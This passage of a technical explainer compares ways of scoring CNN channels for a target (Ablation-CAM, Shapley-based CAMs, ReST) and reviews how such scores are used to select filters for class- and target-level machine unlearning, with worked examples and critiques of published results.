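The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication position by position. The resulting number for each channel measures how recognisable the target is in the region that the channel marks, not what the network does with the channel. For example, a channel that is active on cows but has no connection to the cow score gets a high weight even though it contributes nothing to that score, because its mask leaves the cow visible and the masked picture still gets a high cow score. The softmax also exaggerates differences between channels, since a masked picture with a score of 8 gets about 148 times the weight of one with a score of 3.

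Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy introduced in 2020, changes the network's internal values instead. It sets one feature map to zero and bases the channel's weight on the drop in the target score:

$$\Delta_k = y^c(A) - y^c(A \text{ with } A^k = 0)$$

$C_k$ estimates this drop, so the two agree on a CAM network. A ranking should use the drop unchanged, because it already includes the effect of the channel's activation. Ablation-CAM multiplies the drop by the feature map to draw the heatmap, which counts strongly active channels twice.

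The drop can also understate a channel's contribution. If two channels carry the same evidence and the network needs only one, removing either changes the score little, so both appear unimportant. More generally, the drops needn't add up to the score. In the two-unit example, removing channel 2 lowers the score by 4 and removing channel 3 raises it by 1.5, so the drops add up to 2.5, while the score is 4.5.

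Both methods run the network once per channel, which is slow on large collections of pictures. Cai reports that Score-CAM took over 32 hours to process the 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet validation set with ResNet-50, compared to 30 minutes for Grad-CAM.

The table below applies the methods to the two worked examples, assuming that one fully connected layer follows the feature maps in the second. The table omits Score-CAM because its weights depend on the network's outputs for masked images.

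| Method | Number for each channel | Channels 1, 2 and 3 | Cancellation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 0.5, 0.125, −0.25 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 0.91, 0.17, 0 | 0.2 |
| XGrad-CAM | Activation-weighted average gradient | 0.5, 0.125, −0.25 | 1 |
| HiResCAM | None; values summed over positions | 0.2, 1, −0.5 | 3 |
| LayerCAM | None; values summed over positions | 0.2, 1, 0 | 3 |
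| Ablation-CAM | Drop in the score | 0.2, 1, −0.5 | 3 |

Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM all rank channel 1 first, while the other methods rank channel 2 first. $C_k$ is probably the best starting point for finding which channels produced the score on a picture. It takes no more computation than Grad-CAM, it keeps its sign, and you can check it by zeroing the few top-ranked channels.

### Shapley values

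When channels interact, there is no single obvious way to divide the score among them. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution to this kind of problem in 1953, for players who earn something together and have to share it. The players join one after another, and each is credited with the change in earnings when they join. Since that change depends on who is already there, the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

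$$\phi_k = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \left[ U(S_\pi^k \cup \{k\}) - U(S_\pi^k) \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is one of the n! orders, $S_\pi^k$ is the set of players who join before k, and U is what a set of players earns. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. A player who never changes the earnings gets nothing, two players with the same effect get the same share, all the shares add up to the total, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games.

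In the two-unit example, the channels can be the players and the target score the earnings. The score is 0 with both channels at zero, 6 with channel 2 alone, 0.5 with channel 3 alone, and 4.5 with both. Channel 2 adds 6 if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Channel 3 adds 0.5 if it joins first and subtracts 1.5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The Shapley values and the first-order contributions, 6 and −1.5, both add up to 4.5 but divide it differently.

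Computing the values exactly requires a result for every subset, which means $2^{512}$ results for 512 channels. *Shap-CAM* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the work by sampling a limited number of orders. Its players are the positions in the feature maps rather than the channels, and the earnings are the class probability. A position that hasn't joined yet gets the average value of the whole map. With 100 sampled orders, a 7 by 7 grid of positions requires about 4,900 evaluations, while 512 channels would require about 51,200. Shap-CAM uses the Shapley values directly as the heatmap, so it gives no channel weights. LIFT-CAM, another method that Cai describes, weights the feature maps by Shapley values estimated in a single backward pass with DeepLIFT.

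### ShapleyCAM, and how its argument applies to channels

Cai replaces sampling with a formula. His players are again the positions, each of which brings along the activations of all channels at that point. X is the list of all activations, and $X_j$ is the same list with everything except position j set to zero. In a first-order approximation, position j changes the score by the gradient times $X_j$ when it joins, no matter who joined before. All orders then give the same result, so no averaging is necessary:

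$$\phi_j \approx \sum_k g^k_j A^k_j$$

This is HiResCAM's value at position j. Cai's first theorem therefore implies that HiResCAM's heatmap consists of Shapley values if the first-order approximation holds. Grad-CAM replaces each gradient with the channel's average gradient and loses this property, except where the gradients are all equal, as in the last layer of a CAM network. Cai defends the averaging by arguing that gradients can be noisy, while feature maps preserve the picture's layout more reliably.

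The same argument works for channels, because it never uses the fact that the players are positions. Let $X^k$ be the list with everything except channel k set to zero. To first order, channel k changes the score by the gradient times $X^k$ whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is approximately

$$\phi_k \approx \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij} = C_k$$

For the three-channel example, the products of gradient and activation form a grid with a row for each channel and a column for each position:

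| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Channel 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.15 | 0.7 |

The column sums make up the heatmap, and the row sums are the channel contributions. Both add up to the score.

The weakness of the argument is that it assumes the slope at the actual picture still applies when nearly all channels are at zero. That assumption gave channel 2 a value of 6 instead of 5 in the two-unit example. ShapleyCAM, Cai's own method, therefore adds a second-order term, which accounts for changes in the slope. These changes are described by the Hessian, H, a table of all second derivatives. When player j joins the set S, the second-order part of the change is

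$$\tfrac{1}{2}X_j^\top H X_j - X^\top H X_j + X_S^\top H X_j$$

Each other player joins before j in half of the orders, so averaging over all orders turns the last term into half the sum over the other players. The whole expression then simplifies to $-\tfrac{1}{2}X^\top H X_j$. The derivation again holds for channels if $X^k$ replaces $X_j$.

Suppose two channels have values of 2 and 3, and the score is their product, 6. The first-order estimate gives each channel 6, for a total of twice the score. The second-order term subtracts 3 from each, leaving the correct Shapley values of 3 and 3. But removing either channel would lower the score by the full 6. The first-order estimate predicts the effect of ablation better here than the Shapley value does, because the Shapley value divides credit between the channels and doesn't measure how much the score drops when one is removed.

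ShapleyCAM subtracts the correction from the gradients and averages the result over each channel's positions to get the channel's weight. Like Grad-CAM's weight, this leaves out how active the channel is. Ranking channels by Shapley value would require multiplying the corrected gradients by the activations before adding them up. The method needs only the Hessian's product with X, not the whole Hessian, and computing that product takes one additional backward pass. On ResNet-50, ShapleyCAM took 40 minutes to process the ImageNet validation set, while Grad-CAM took 30.

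### Scores before and after the softmax

All these methods also depend on which number counts as the target score. Because a class's probability also depends on the scores of the other classes, using it changes Grad-CAM's heatmaps. Cai works out how, and the same formula applies to the channel weights:

$$\alpha_k^{\text{post}} = p^c \sum_{m \neq c} p^m \left( \alpha_k^c - \alpha_k^m \right)$$

Here $p^c$ is the probability of the target, and $p^m$ is the probability of another class $m$. After the softmax, a channel's weight depends on how much more the channel raises the target's score than the scores of competing classes, and more probable classes count more.

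Scoring channels after the softmax instead of before it can change their ranking. On the pasture photograph, the grass channel contributes 3 points to the cow score and 2 to the horse score. Suppose another channel responds to cow faces and contributes 2 points to "cow" and none to "horse". Before the softmax, the grass channel comes first, with 3 points against 2. If "horse" is the only serious competitor, the ranking after the softmax depends on how much each channel adds to the lead over "horse". Grass adds 1 point and cow faces add 2, so the cow-face channel comes first.

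This is a reason to use the probability when looking for filters specific to a target. But the probability only compares the target with other classes that the network rates as likely for that picture. If the other likely class were "fish", the grass channel would probably rank first again.

Probabilities also cause a numerical problem, because when the network is almost certain, all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so are all the weights. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and Grad-CAM failed to highlight the animal when the probability was the target score. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor $p^c$, which is the same for all channels, but the factors $p^m$ remain. An average of such weights over many pictures would therefore depend mostly on the pictures that the network was unsure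 about.

Cai proposes to add the two scores together, using the logarithm of the probability. The sum, which he calls ReST, gives the weight

$$\alpha_k^{\text{ReST}} = \alpha_k^c + \sum_{m \neq c} p^m \left( \alpha_k^c - \alpha_k^m \right)$$

On a picture the network is sure about, this weight is nearly the same as the weight before the softmax, so it doesn't vanish. For the same reason, it does little to separate cow channels from grass channels. In the pasture example, the grass channel gets $3 + p^{\text{horse}}$ and the cow-face channel gets $2 + 2p^{\text{horse}}$, so the grass channel has the larger weight whenever the probability of "horse" is below 1.

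The experimental support for ReST is mixed. In a comparison on ResNet-18, the score before the softmax had the highest ADCC rating, 77.80, followed by ReST with 77.22 and the probability with 76.38. ReST did better on most of the other measures. The comparison is supposed to use Grad-CAM throughout, but the ReST figures are identical to those Cai reports elsewhere for ShapleyCAM, so the ReST row may contain results from the wrong method.

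### How much the second-order term changes

Cai tested ShapleyCAM with ReST on eight convolutional networks and four sizes of the Swin Transformer, which uses attention instead of convolutions in most of its layers. Cai rated the heatmaps, not the channel rankings, on all 50,000 validation pictures. In the layer before the final pooling (for VGG-16, before a pooling layer that is followed by fully connected layers), ShapleyCAM had a higher ADCC rating than Grad-CAM on all 12 networks and the highest rating of all the methods compared on nine of them.

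The gains over Grad-CAM were only 0.05 to 0.15 points, while Grad-CAM scored 75 to 81 points and heatmaps made with random channel weights scored 45 to 51. The networks' structure helps explain why the second-order term changes the scores so little. In 11 of the 12 networks, only pooling and a linear layer follow the chosen feature maps, so the second derivatives of the score before the softmax are zero. The remaining layers in VGG-16 are piecewise linear, which has the same effect. The correction therefore comes entirely from the softmax part of ReST, and it shrinks as the network becomes more certain.

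The results were very different in an earlier layer of the Swin Transformers, which is followed by attention and further nonlinear steps. Random channel weights scored between 46 and 50 points there, Grad-CAM between 27 and 36, and ShapleyCAM between 40 and 50. Only the variants that set negative products to zero before summing the channels did clearly better than random weights, and Cai suspects that they were just locating the foreground. He suggests that attention may be too complex for a first- or second-order approximation. A list of channels based on such weights would need an independent check before being used to edit that layer.

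## From channel scores to a list of filters for one target

A channel score describes one channel on one picture, but anyone who wants to prune or edit a network needs a single list of filters for the whole target. Getting from the scores to the list usually takes six steps:

1. Choose the layers to search, the target score and the pictures.
2. Calculate a score for every channel on every picture.
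3. Combine each channel's scores over the pictures into one number.
4. Compare this number with the same channel's numbers for other targets.
5. Keep the channels above a threshold.
6. Find the parameters that belong to those channels.

Some methods skip the fourth step. Every step involves a choice that can change the list, even if the channel score formula stays the same.

### Layers, pictures and averages

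Scores from different layers are hard to compare. In a network of ReLUs and linear layers without biases, the first-order contributions $C_k$ in each layer add up to the target score. If that score is 10, the average contribution is 0.16 in a layer of 64 channels and 0.02 in a layer of 512, so a single threshold for the whole network would favour filters from the narrower layer. *Orthogonal Soft Pruning for Efficient Class Unlearning* (Gong, Yang and Tang, 2025) avoids this problem by ranking each layer separately and taking the same fraction of filters from each. In *UnAct*, Abdul Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) search only the last block of a ResNet-18, where they expect the features to be most specific to a class. Both papers are about unlearning, which means changing a trained network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, here all the pictures of one class.

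A few pictures can be enough to choose the channels. Abdul Muizz and colleagues compare their edited network with one retrained from scratch without the deleted class. They add the accuracy gap on that class to the gap on the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the total was 1.72 percentage points when they chose the channels from one picture, 0.21 with five pictures and 0.08 with all 5,000. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 12.19 points with one picture, 1.37 with five and 1.14 with all 500. But more pictures don't help if they all share the same bias, such as every cow being on pasture.

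The method of combining the pictures can decide which channel comes first. Suppose that three channels make these contributions to the cow score on four pictures of cows:

| Channel | Contributions | Mean | Mean absolute value | Times in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 3, −3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

R ranks first by mean, P by mean absolute value, and Q by number of first places. The mean is the natural choice for deletion because it estimates how much the average cow score would fall without the channel. The mean absolute value also selects channels that lower the target's score, and deleting one of those would raise it. Counting first places prevents one unusual picture from deciding the ranking, but it ignores the size of the contributions. In a real network, researchers would count how often a channel is among the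 top 50 or 100, for example, rather than how often it comes first.

### Comparing the target with other classes

A channel can have a high score for cows because it has a high score for everything. Suppose that three channels in a middle layer contribute to the score of the correct class as follows:

| Channel | Cow score on cow pictures | Horse score on horse pictures | Boat score on boat pictures | Cow minus mean of the others |
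|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Cow faces | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Grass | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.1 |

The edge channel has the highest cow score. But deleting it would lower the scores of all three classes by about 4 points, and the network would probably get worse at recognising all of them. Subtracting each channel's mean score for the other two classes from its cow score moves the edge channel to last place.

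In the last layer of a CAM network, deleting such a channel may be useless rather than harmful. If the channel has the same weight for every class, it adds the same amount to every score, so removing it never changes which class scores highest. Whether deleting it is useless or harmful, the channel doesn't belong on the list.

A channel's score for the target can be compared with its mean score for the other classes or with the highest of those scores. The grass channel's score for "cow" is 1.1 points above the mean, but only 0.2 above its score for "horse". With hundreds of classes, most of them unrelated to grass, the mean would be close to zero and the channel would look specific to cows. Comparing with the highest score protects the recognition of horses, but it may leave too few channels to delete. Xu and colleagues, whose method the next section describes, use an "essential graph" to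 find parameters that both the forgotten and the retained targets need.

### Where to cut the list

The ranking doesn't determine how many channels to select, and the right number varies between datasets. UnAct weakens the parameters of the selected channels instead of deleting them. In one round on CIFAR-10, selecting the top quarter of the 512 channels brought the network within 0.15 points of the retrained one. Selecting only the top tenth left a gap of 61.56 points, because the network still classified most pictures of the class correctly. On CIFAR-100, where the best setting weakened each channel less, the top tenth worked better, leaving a gap of 1.14 points compared to 4.17 for the top quarter. Abdul Muizz and colleagues found these cut-offs by testing many settings.

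The stated percentage can also understate the length of the list. In its best setting on CIFAR-10, UnAct selects the top 1%, or six channels, in each of 20 rounds, with new scores each round. A weakened channel drops in the ranking, so later rounds mostly select new ones. The final list can therefore reach 120 channels, almost a quarter of the layer.

Taking a fixed fraction of the filters at least limits the damage when the scores are unreliable. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an older unlearning method, weakens every parameter whose importance for the deleted class exceeds a multiple of its importance for the whole training set, with no limit on how many parameters it selects. With few pictures, the importance estimates are noisy. When Abdul Muizz and colleagues gave the method five CIFAR-10 pictures, its result was 89.85 points from the retrained network, compared with 0.29 when it had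 the whole class. Choosing a new threshold for the smaller sample only reduced the gap to 87.47 points.

### From channels to parameters

Editing a channel requires finding the parameters that produce it and the parameters that read it:

- **The filter**, meaning all its weights.
- **The bias**, if the layer has one.
- **The normalization parameters.** Many networks rescale each channel after the convolution, using a learned scale and shift as well as a mean and standard deviation stored during training.
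- **The next layer's weights for this channel.** In a convolutional layer, these are nine weights in every 3 by 3 filter. In a final linear layer, there is one weight per class.

Setting only the filter to zero may not silence the channel. If z is the output of the convolution, batch normalization turns it into

$$\frac{w(z-\mu)}{\sigma} + b$$

where w is the scale, b the shift, μ the stored mean and σ the stored standard deviation. With w = 1, μ = 2, σ = 1 and b = 3, a filter of zeros gives z = 0 and a channel with the value 1 at every position of every picture. An editor who wants the channel to be zero must also set the scale and shift to zero.

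Even that isn't enough in a ResNet, which adds each block's input to its output, so the channel still receives whatever comes through this shortcut. Removing the weights that take the channel as input works regardless of where the signal comes from, but the channel also feeds into later shortcuts, not just the next convolution.

UnAct shows how much the choice of which parameters to edit matters. It weakens both a channel's incoming parameters (the filter, scale and shift) and its outgoing weights. Abdul Muizz and colleagues also tried weakening only one of the two on the same channels. On CIFAR-10, weakening only the outgoing weights reduced accuracy on the deleted class to 0.6%, while weakening only the incoming parameters left it at 51.7%. On CIFAR-100, weakening only the outgoing weights left it at 41.4%. Only weakening both reduced it to zero on both datasets. Someone who had edited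 only one side might have concluded that the list of channels was wrong.

The type of edit also matters. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, selected neurons in a ResNet-50 and set their incoming weights to zero. Accuracy on the target CIFAR-10 class fell to 3%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 97%. Adding Gaussian noise to the selected neurons instead left accuracy on the target class at 95% and reduced it to 79% on the others.

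The list can also be learned directly. In *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering*, Poppi, Sarto and colleagues (2023) give every filter and every bias a number between 0 and 1 for each class and multiply the parameters by it. They keep the original weights fixed and train only these numbers, so that the numbers for "cow" make the network fail on cows but not on other classes. A penalty keeps most of the numbers close to 1. Training therefore takes the other classes into account, but it finds a set of filters whose suppression has this effect, which need not be the set that encodes cows.

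### Scores for how a channel responds

Many selection methods don't use CAM weights at all. Gong and colleagues find the highest activation in each feature map, average it over pictures of the target and over pictures of all other classes, and subtract:

$$D_k = \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{target}} \max_{i,j} A^k_{ij}(x) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{x \,\in\, \text{others}} \max_{i,j} A^k_{ij}(x)$$

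They then weaken the filters with the largest differences, reducing those higher on the list more. With their usual setting and a list of 20 filters, the first loses 95% of its strength, the tenth 50% and the last 40%. Weakening the top 5% of filters in each layer of a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class from 96% to 0%, and on the other classes from 94.13% to 90.34%.

The filters on this list were not specific to the deleted class, however. When Gong and colleagues removed them completely, accuracy on the other classes fell to 66.47%. The result also depended on special training. They had trained the network with an additional penalty,

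$$\lVert WW^\top - I \rVert_F$$

where each row of W contains the weights of one filter. The penalty is zero when every filter has length 1 and any two filters are at right angles, so it discourages filters from duplicating each other. In a network without this training, the same rule with the same 5% left accuracy on the deleted class at 43.30%, and the other classes did slightly worse than in the specially trained network. The activation difference may therefore be of less use for networks that already exist.

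A difference also favours channels with large activations. If a channel has an average activation of 10 on the target and 8 on other pictures, the difference is 2. Another channel with 1.5 and 0 has a difference of only 1.5, although it responds to nothing but the target. Dividing by the sum corrects for this:

$$\rho_k = \frac{a_f - a_r}{a_f + a_r}$$

Here $a_f$ is the channel's mean activation on the class to be forgotten and $a_r$ is its mean activation on the retained classes. This selectivity is 0.11 for the first channel and 1 for the second. But it is also 1 for a channel that is almost always inactive, with mean activations of 0.02 and 0, so a list would need a minimum activation as well.

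UnAct uses ρ only to check its selection. It ranks channels by $a_f$ without using the other classes, so the edge channel from the earlier example could in principle rank first. To see whether this happens in practice, Abdul Muizz and colleagues took the top quarter of the 512 channels in the last block and measured their selectivity and their share of the layer's total activation.

| Dataset | Selectivity ρ | Share on the forgotten class | Share on retained classes | Ratio of the shares |
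|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 83.7% | 19.1% | 4.38 |
| CIFAR-20 | 0.414 | 74.6% | 23.4% | 3.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.298 | 64.0% | 25.2% | 2.54 |

The selected channels favour the forgotten class, but less so when more classes share the same 512 channels. CIFAR-20 contains the same images as CIFAR-100 with broader labels, so the drop from 3.19 to 2.54 can't be due to different images. On CIFAR-100, the selected quarter of the channels carries about a quarter of the activation on the other classes, as a random quarter would on average. Skipping the comparison worked fairly well with ten classes, but with 100 it gave the retained classes no protection. Abdul Muizz and colleagues suspect that sharing channels is one reason their method lost about 1.4 points of accuracy on the retained CIFAR-100 classes for each additional class they deleted.

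Reducing accuracy on a class to zero is weak evidence that the list of filters is right, because switching off the class's output also does this without selecting any filters. Abdul Muizz and colleagues used that method on CIFAR-10 and got within 0.09 points of the retrained network.

Another way to exclude general-purpose channels comes from text search. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Unlearning via Class-Discriminative Pruning*, score channels with TF-IDF, a measure of how characteristic a word is of a document. In its common form, the score of word t in document e is

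$$\frac{n_{t,e}}{\sum_s n_{s,e}} \cdot \log\frac{|E|}{|E_t|}$$

The first factor is the word's share of all words in the document. In the second, |E| is the number of documents and |E_t| is the number that contain the word. For a network, a channel's output replaces the word, and the feature maps of a class replace the document. With ten classes, a channel present in all of them scores zero, because log(10/10) is 0. The second factor is 2.3 for a channel present in only one class and 1.6 for a channel present in two. Since most channels are at least slightly active on every class, the result depends on how much activity counts as "present".

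Wang, Guo and colleagues developed the method for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without sharing their data. They prune the channels with the highest scores, then fine-tune the network to restore its accuracy, according to the survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024).

Gong and colleagues compared the TF-IDF method with their own. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, both reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero. Accuracy on the other classes was 92.10% with the TF-IDF method, which took 873 seconds, and 90.34% with theirs, which took 0.13 seconds. These results don't show which score finds better filters, because only the TF-IDF result included fine-tuning. With three to five epochs of fine-tuning, their method reached 92.47%.

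### Scores for what a channel contributes

All the scores in the previous part measure responses, which need not affect the target score. UnAct reports this problem in a vision transformer. When Abdul Muizz and colleagues ranked its neurons by positive activation, editing the network only reduced its gap from the retrained one from 98.11 to 95.41 points. They then multiplied each neuron's activation by the effect of its outgoing weights on the class score, much like the contribution $C_k$, and the gap fell to 11.49 points. They tuned the settings for each version separately, so the improvement probably comes from the new score. Their explanation is that a neuron in a transformer reaches the classifier only through its outgoing weights, while the classifier in a ResNet reads the channels of the last block directly.

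Chang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation, which also measures contributions. It starts with the output for the target and distributes it backwards, layer by layer:

$$R_k = \sum_m \frac{a_k w_{km}}{\sum_l a_l w_{lm}} R_m$$

$R_m$ is the relevance of unit m in the later layer, $a_k$ is the activation of unit k in the earlier layer, and $w_{km}$ is the weight between them. Suppose unit m has a relevance of 8 and receives an input of 3 from one unit and 1 from another. Unit m then passes a relevance of 6 to the first unit and 2 to the second. If only a linear layer without bias separates the channels from the target score, each channel's relevance is its weight times its activation, which is again the contribution.

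To make the list, Chang and colleagues ran 36 pictures of the digit 1 through a network trained on handwritten digits. They noted the most relevant neurons for each picture and ranked them by how often they appeared. The neurons were in a fully connected layer, so the results may not carry over to convolutional channels.

The length of each picture's list made a large difference. Cutting off 16% of the layer reduced accuracy on the digit to 0.5% when the lists held the top 50 neurons, but only to 34% when they held the top 100. Chang and colleagues think the longer lists include neurons of little relevance. Ties may also contribute, because the count can't separate neurons that appear on every picture's list. On CIFAR-10, however, lists of 150 and 200 neurons gave nearly the same results.

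The choice of rule for distributing relevance mattered less, at least among closely related rules. When Chang and colleagues cut off 20% of the layer with the shorter lists, accuracy on the digit was 0.1% with four variants of relevance propagation and 83% with PatternAttribution, a related method. The ranking ignores other classes, but accuracy on the other digits stayed at 95% or more in all these tests. Chang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, meaning that the remaining neurons can make up for the loss.

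The same kind of score can serve the opposite purpose. Lv, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *FGP* (short for Feature-Gradient-Prune), want to make networks smaller without losing any class. They calculate a Grad-CAM-style heatmap for each channel and class, add up its values to get the importance $I_{k,d}$ of channel k for class d, and then add up the classes:

$$I_k = \sum_d I_{k,d}$$

The method keeps the channels with the highest totals and removes the rest. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, a pruned VGG-16 reached 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Lv and colleagues describe as comparable to the full network. For unlearning, one would instead look for channels with a high $I_{k,d}$ for the target and a low total for the other classes.

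Lv and colleagues intend to keep the channels that support all classes and remove those that are useful only for some. Summing a channel's importance across classes doesn't guarantee this, because a channel with an importance of 10 for one class and 0 for nine others has the same total as a channel with an importance of 1 for all ten. The smallest value across the classes would distinguish them. The good accuracy doesn't show that the sum selects the right channels, because fine-tuning can compensate for a poor choice.

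### Targets that are not classes

To score channels for a concept such as "blue eyes", someone has to add an output for it, as with grass in the cow classifier. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, do this with the help of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors that are similar if picture and text match. They train a small branch that reads the channel means from all layers of the classifier and imitates CLIP's vector for the picture. The score for concept t is then

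$$S^t = h(z) \cdot E(t)$$

where z contains the channel means, h is the trained branch and E(t) is CLIP's vector for the text. Since the branch can compare a picture with any text, nobody has to label pictures for each concept.

The rest follows Grad-CAM, with $S^t$ as the target score. Multiplying the resulting weight by the channel mean gives the channel's importance for the concept. To choose a layer, Kuroki and Yamasaki replace the 20 most important channels in each layer, one after another, with an average value and measure how quickly the concept score falls.

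CE-FAM combines channels because it found that no single channel represents a concept well and that the best match changes from picture to picture. The benefit was small on one measure, the share of the heatmap that lies on the annotated concept. On ResNet-50, this share was 15.4% for CE-FAM and 14.6% for CLIP-Dissect, which uses individual channels. CLIP-Dissect did better for materials. These figures again measure the quality of the heatmaps, not of the list of channels.

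Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, use a concept vector instead of a trained branch. A segmentation model cuts out the parts of pictures that show the concept, such as blue eyes, and parts that show other concepts. The vector is the difference between the network's average activations on the two groups. Averaged over positions, this gives one weight per channel:

$$v_k = \mu_k^+ - \mu_k^-$$

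This is nearly the same as Gong and colleagues' activation difference, except that it compares parts of pictures and uses mean instead of maximum activations. Cutting out the concept helps because a cow without its background no longer activates the grass channel. But the method can't separate properties that occupy the same area, such as "yellow" and "yellow throat" in the earlier bird example.

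Scoring channels for a concept adds several sources of error. CLIP or the segmentation model may identify the concept incorrectly, and the error affects every later step. A trained branch can also divide weight arbitrarily between redundant channels. If two channels always have the same value, a branch that uses only the first, only the second or half of each makes identical predictions, but the three versions rank the channels differently. The difference of means avoids this by giving both channels the same weight.

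High weights also don't show that the original network uses the concept. Both methods check this. Kuroki and Yamasaki replace the concept's channels again and measure the fall in the class probability. Elisha and colleagues calculate the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the gradient of the class score, which is positive if a small step in the concept's direction raises that score. Passing either check is evidence that the channels affect the class, but they may do so for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, a channel that responds to both blue eyes and snow could pass both checks because of the snow.

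## Removing one target by pruning the channels Grad-CAM selects

*Towards Efficient Target-Level Machine Unlearning Based on Essential Graph* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses Grad-CAM's channel weights to remove one object or attribute from a network while keeping the others that appear in the same pictures.

Most unlearning methods work on whole pictures. Suppose a network should stop recognising people, and its training set contains one picture of a person and another of a person next to a bus. Removing both pictures also removes what the network learned about buses, while removing only the first leaves what it learned about people from the second. Xu and colleagues therefore propose target-level unlearning, in which the edited network should behave as though the target had never appeared in any training picture.

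### The selection rule

The method has two settings, the number of layers to search (σ) and the fraction of channels to select in each layer (δ). It works as follows:

1. For each target, including those to be kept, take one picture that contains it.
2. Calculate the Grad-CAM weight of every channel in the last σ convolutional layers for that target.
3. In each layer, put the fraction δ of channels with the highest weights on the target's list.
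4. Give a channel |Y| points if it is on the list of the target to be removed, where |Y| is the number of targets. Subtract one point for every retained target that also has the channel on its list.
5. Prune the channels with a total of exactly |Y|.

For example, a network might recognise three attributes of faces, "Smiling", "No Beard" and "Eyeglasses", and the operator might want to remove "Eyeglasses". A channel that is only on the eyeglasses list gets 3 points. A channel that is also on the smiling list gets 2, and a channel on all three lists gets 1. The method prunes only the channels with 3 points. It keeps any channel that is on the list of at least one retained target, so the difference between 2 and 1 has no effect.

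Xu and colleagues call the lists for one target an "essential graph". Its nodes are the selected channels, and its edges connect every selected channel in one layer to every selected channel in the next. They describe the edges as routes that carry a target's features through the network, but the graph includes an edge even where the learned connection is weak. Pruning uses only the nodes, so the method would prune the same channels without the edges.

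The rule becomes stricter as the number of targets grows. If the lists were unrelated to each other, the share of a layer that the method prunes would be

$$\delta(1-\delta)^{|Y|-1}$$

If the lists were random, a δ of 10% would prune 8.1% of the layer's channels with three targets, 3.9% with ten and 0.0003% with a hundred. Raising δ eventually reduces the share pruned, because the retained targets' lists get longer too. At 100%, every channel is on every list and the method prunes nothing. Real lists aren't random, but the rank correlation of 0.076 that Selvaraju and colleagues found between different classes suggests that they may be close to it.

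Xu and colleagues applied the rule to a ResNet-18 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with δ at 5%. Some channels remained after the comparison with the other classes, fewer in the earlier layers than in the later ones. It is surprising that any remained, because if all 999 other classes had lists, the average channel would be on about 50 of them. Either a few channels are very specific to one class, or the comparison included fewer classes. The paper doesn't give the number of classes compared.

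Speed is a major reason for using Grad-CAM here. Xu and colleagues considered ablation but thought that removing channels one at a time would take too long in a large network. In their tests on faces, building the graphs took 33 to 123 seconds and pruning took at most 0.05 seconds, while retraining took about four and a half hours.

### Removing two targets at once

When the operator wants to remove two targets, the rule would keep the channels they share. Suppose the operator wants to remove "No Beard" and "Eyeglasses" and keep "Smiling". A channel on the lists for "No Beard" and "Eyeglasses", but not on the list for "Smiling", gets 3 + 3 = 6 points. The rule prunes only channels with exactly 3 points, so this channel stays.

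Pruning the channels whose totals are positive multiples of |Y| works because there are always fewer than |Y| retained targets. Pruning every channel with at least 3 points would also remove channels on all three lists, which get 5 points, and that could damage the recognition of smiles.

The paper doesn't discuss this case. Xu (2025) repeats the rule unchanged in a chapter on the same method in the doctoral thesis *Towards Efficient Machine Unlearning Based on Explainable Techniques*. In the one experiment that removed two targets, accuracy on both fell to zero. Either the software used a different rule, or pruning the channels on only one of the two lists was enough.

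### Does the weight of a map apply to its filter?

Grad-CAM gives weights to feature maps, but the method prunes filters. Xu and colleagues argue that the weight α, which measures how important a map is for the target, also measures the importance of the filter, because for a given input the map depends only on the layer's filters.

The second step is fine, since removing a filter removes the map it produces. The problem is the word "importance". As a slope, α describes how the score responds to small changes in the map, and the slope for the filter's own weights is different:

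$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_k} = \sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}\, x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the input patch at each position where the filter is active, and $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the score there. If two filters have the same α but one receives inputs ten times as large, the same change in its weights changes the score ten times as much.

Neither slope is the right measure for pruning, because a filter with a very large α can be inactive on the chosen picture, and pruning it would then not change the score on that picture. Ranking by the contribution $C_k$ would have avoided this without an additional backward pass.

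Xu and colleagues also calculate α from the target's probability instead of the score before it is converted to a probability. This probably doesn't change the lists for the face attributes. If each attribute has its own yes/no output, the conversion multiplies all the weights on one picture by the same number. In a network with a softmax over many classes, it can change the order of the weights.

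### Can one picture stand for all?

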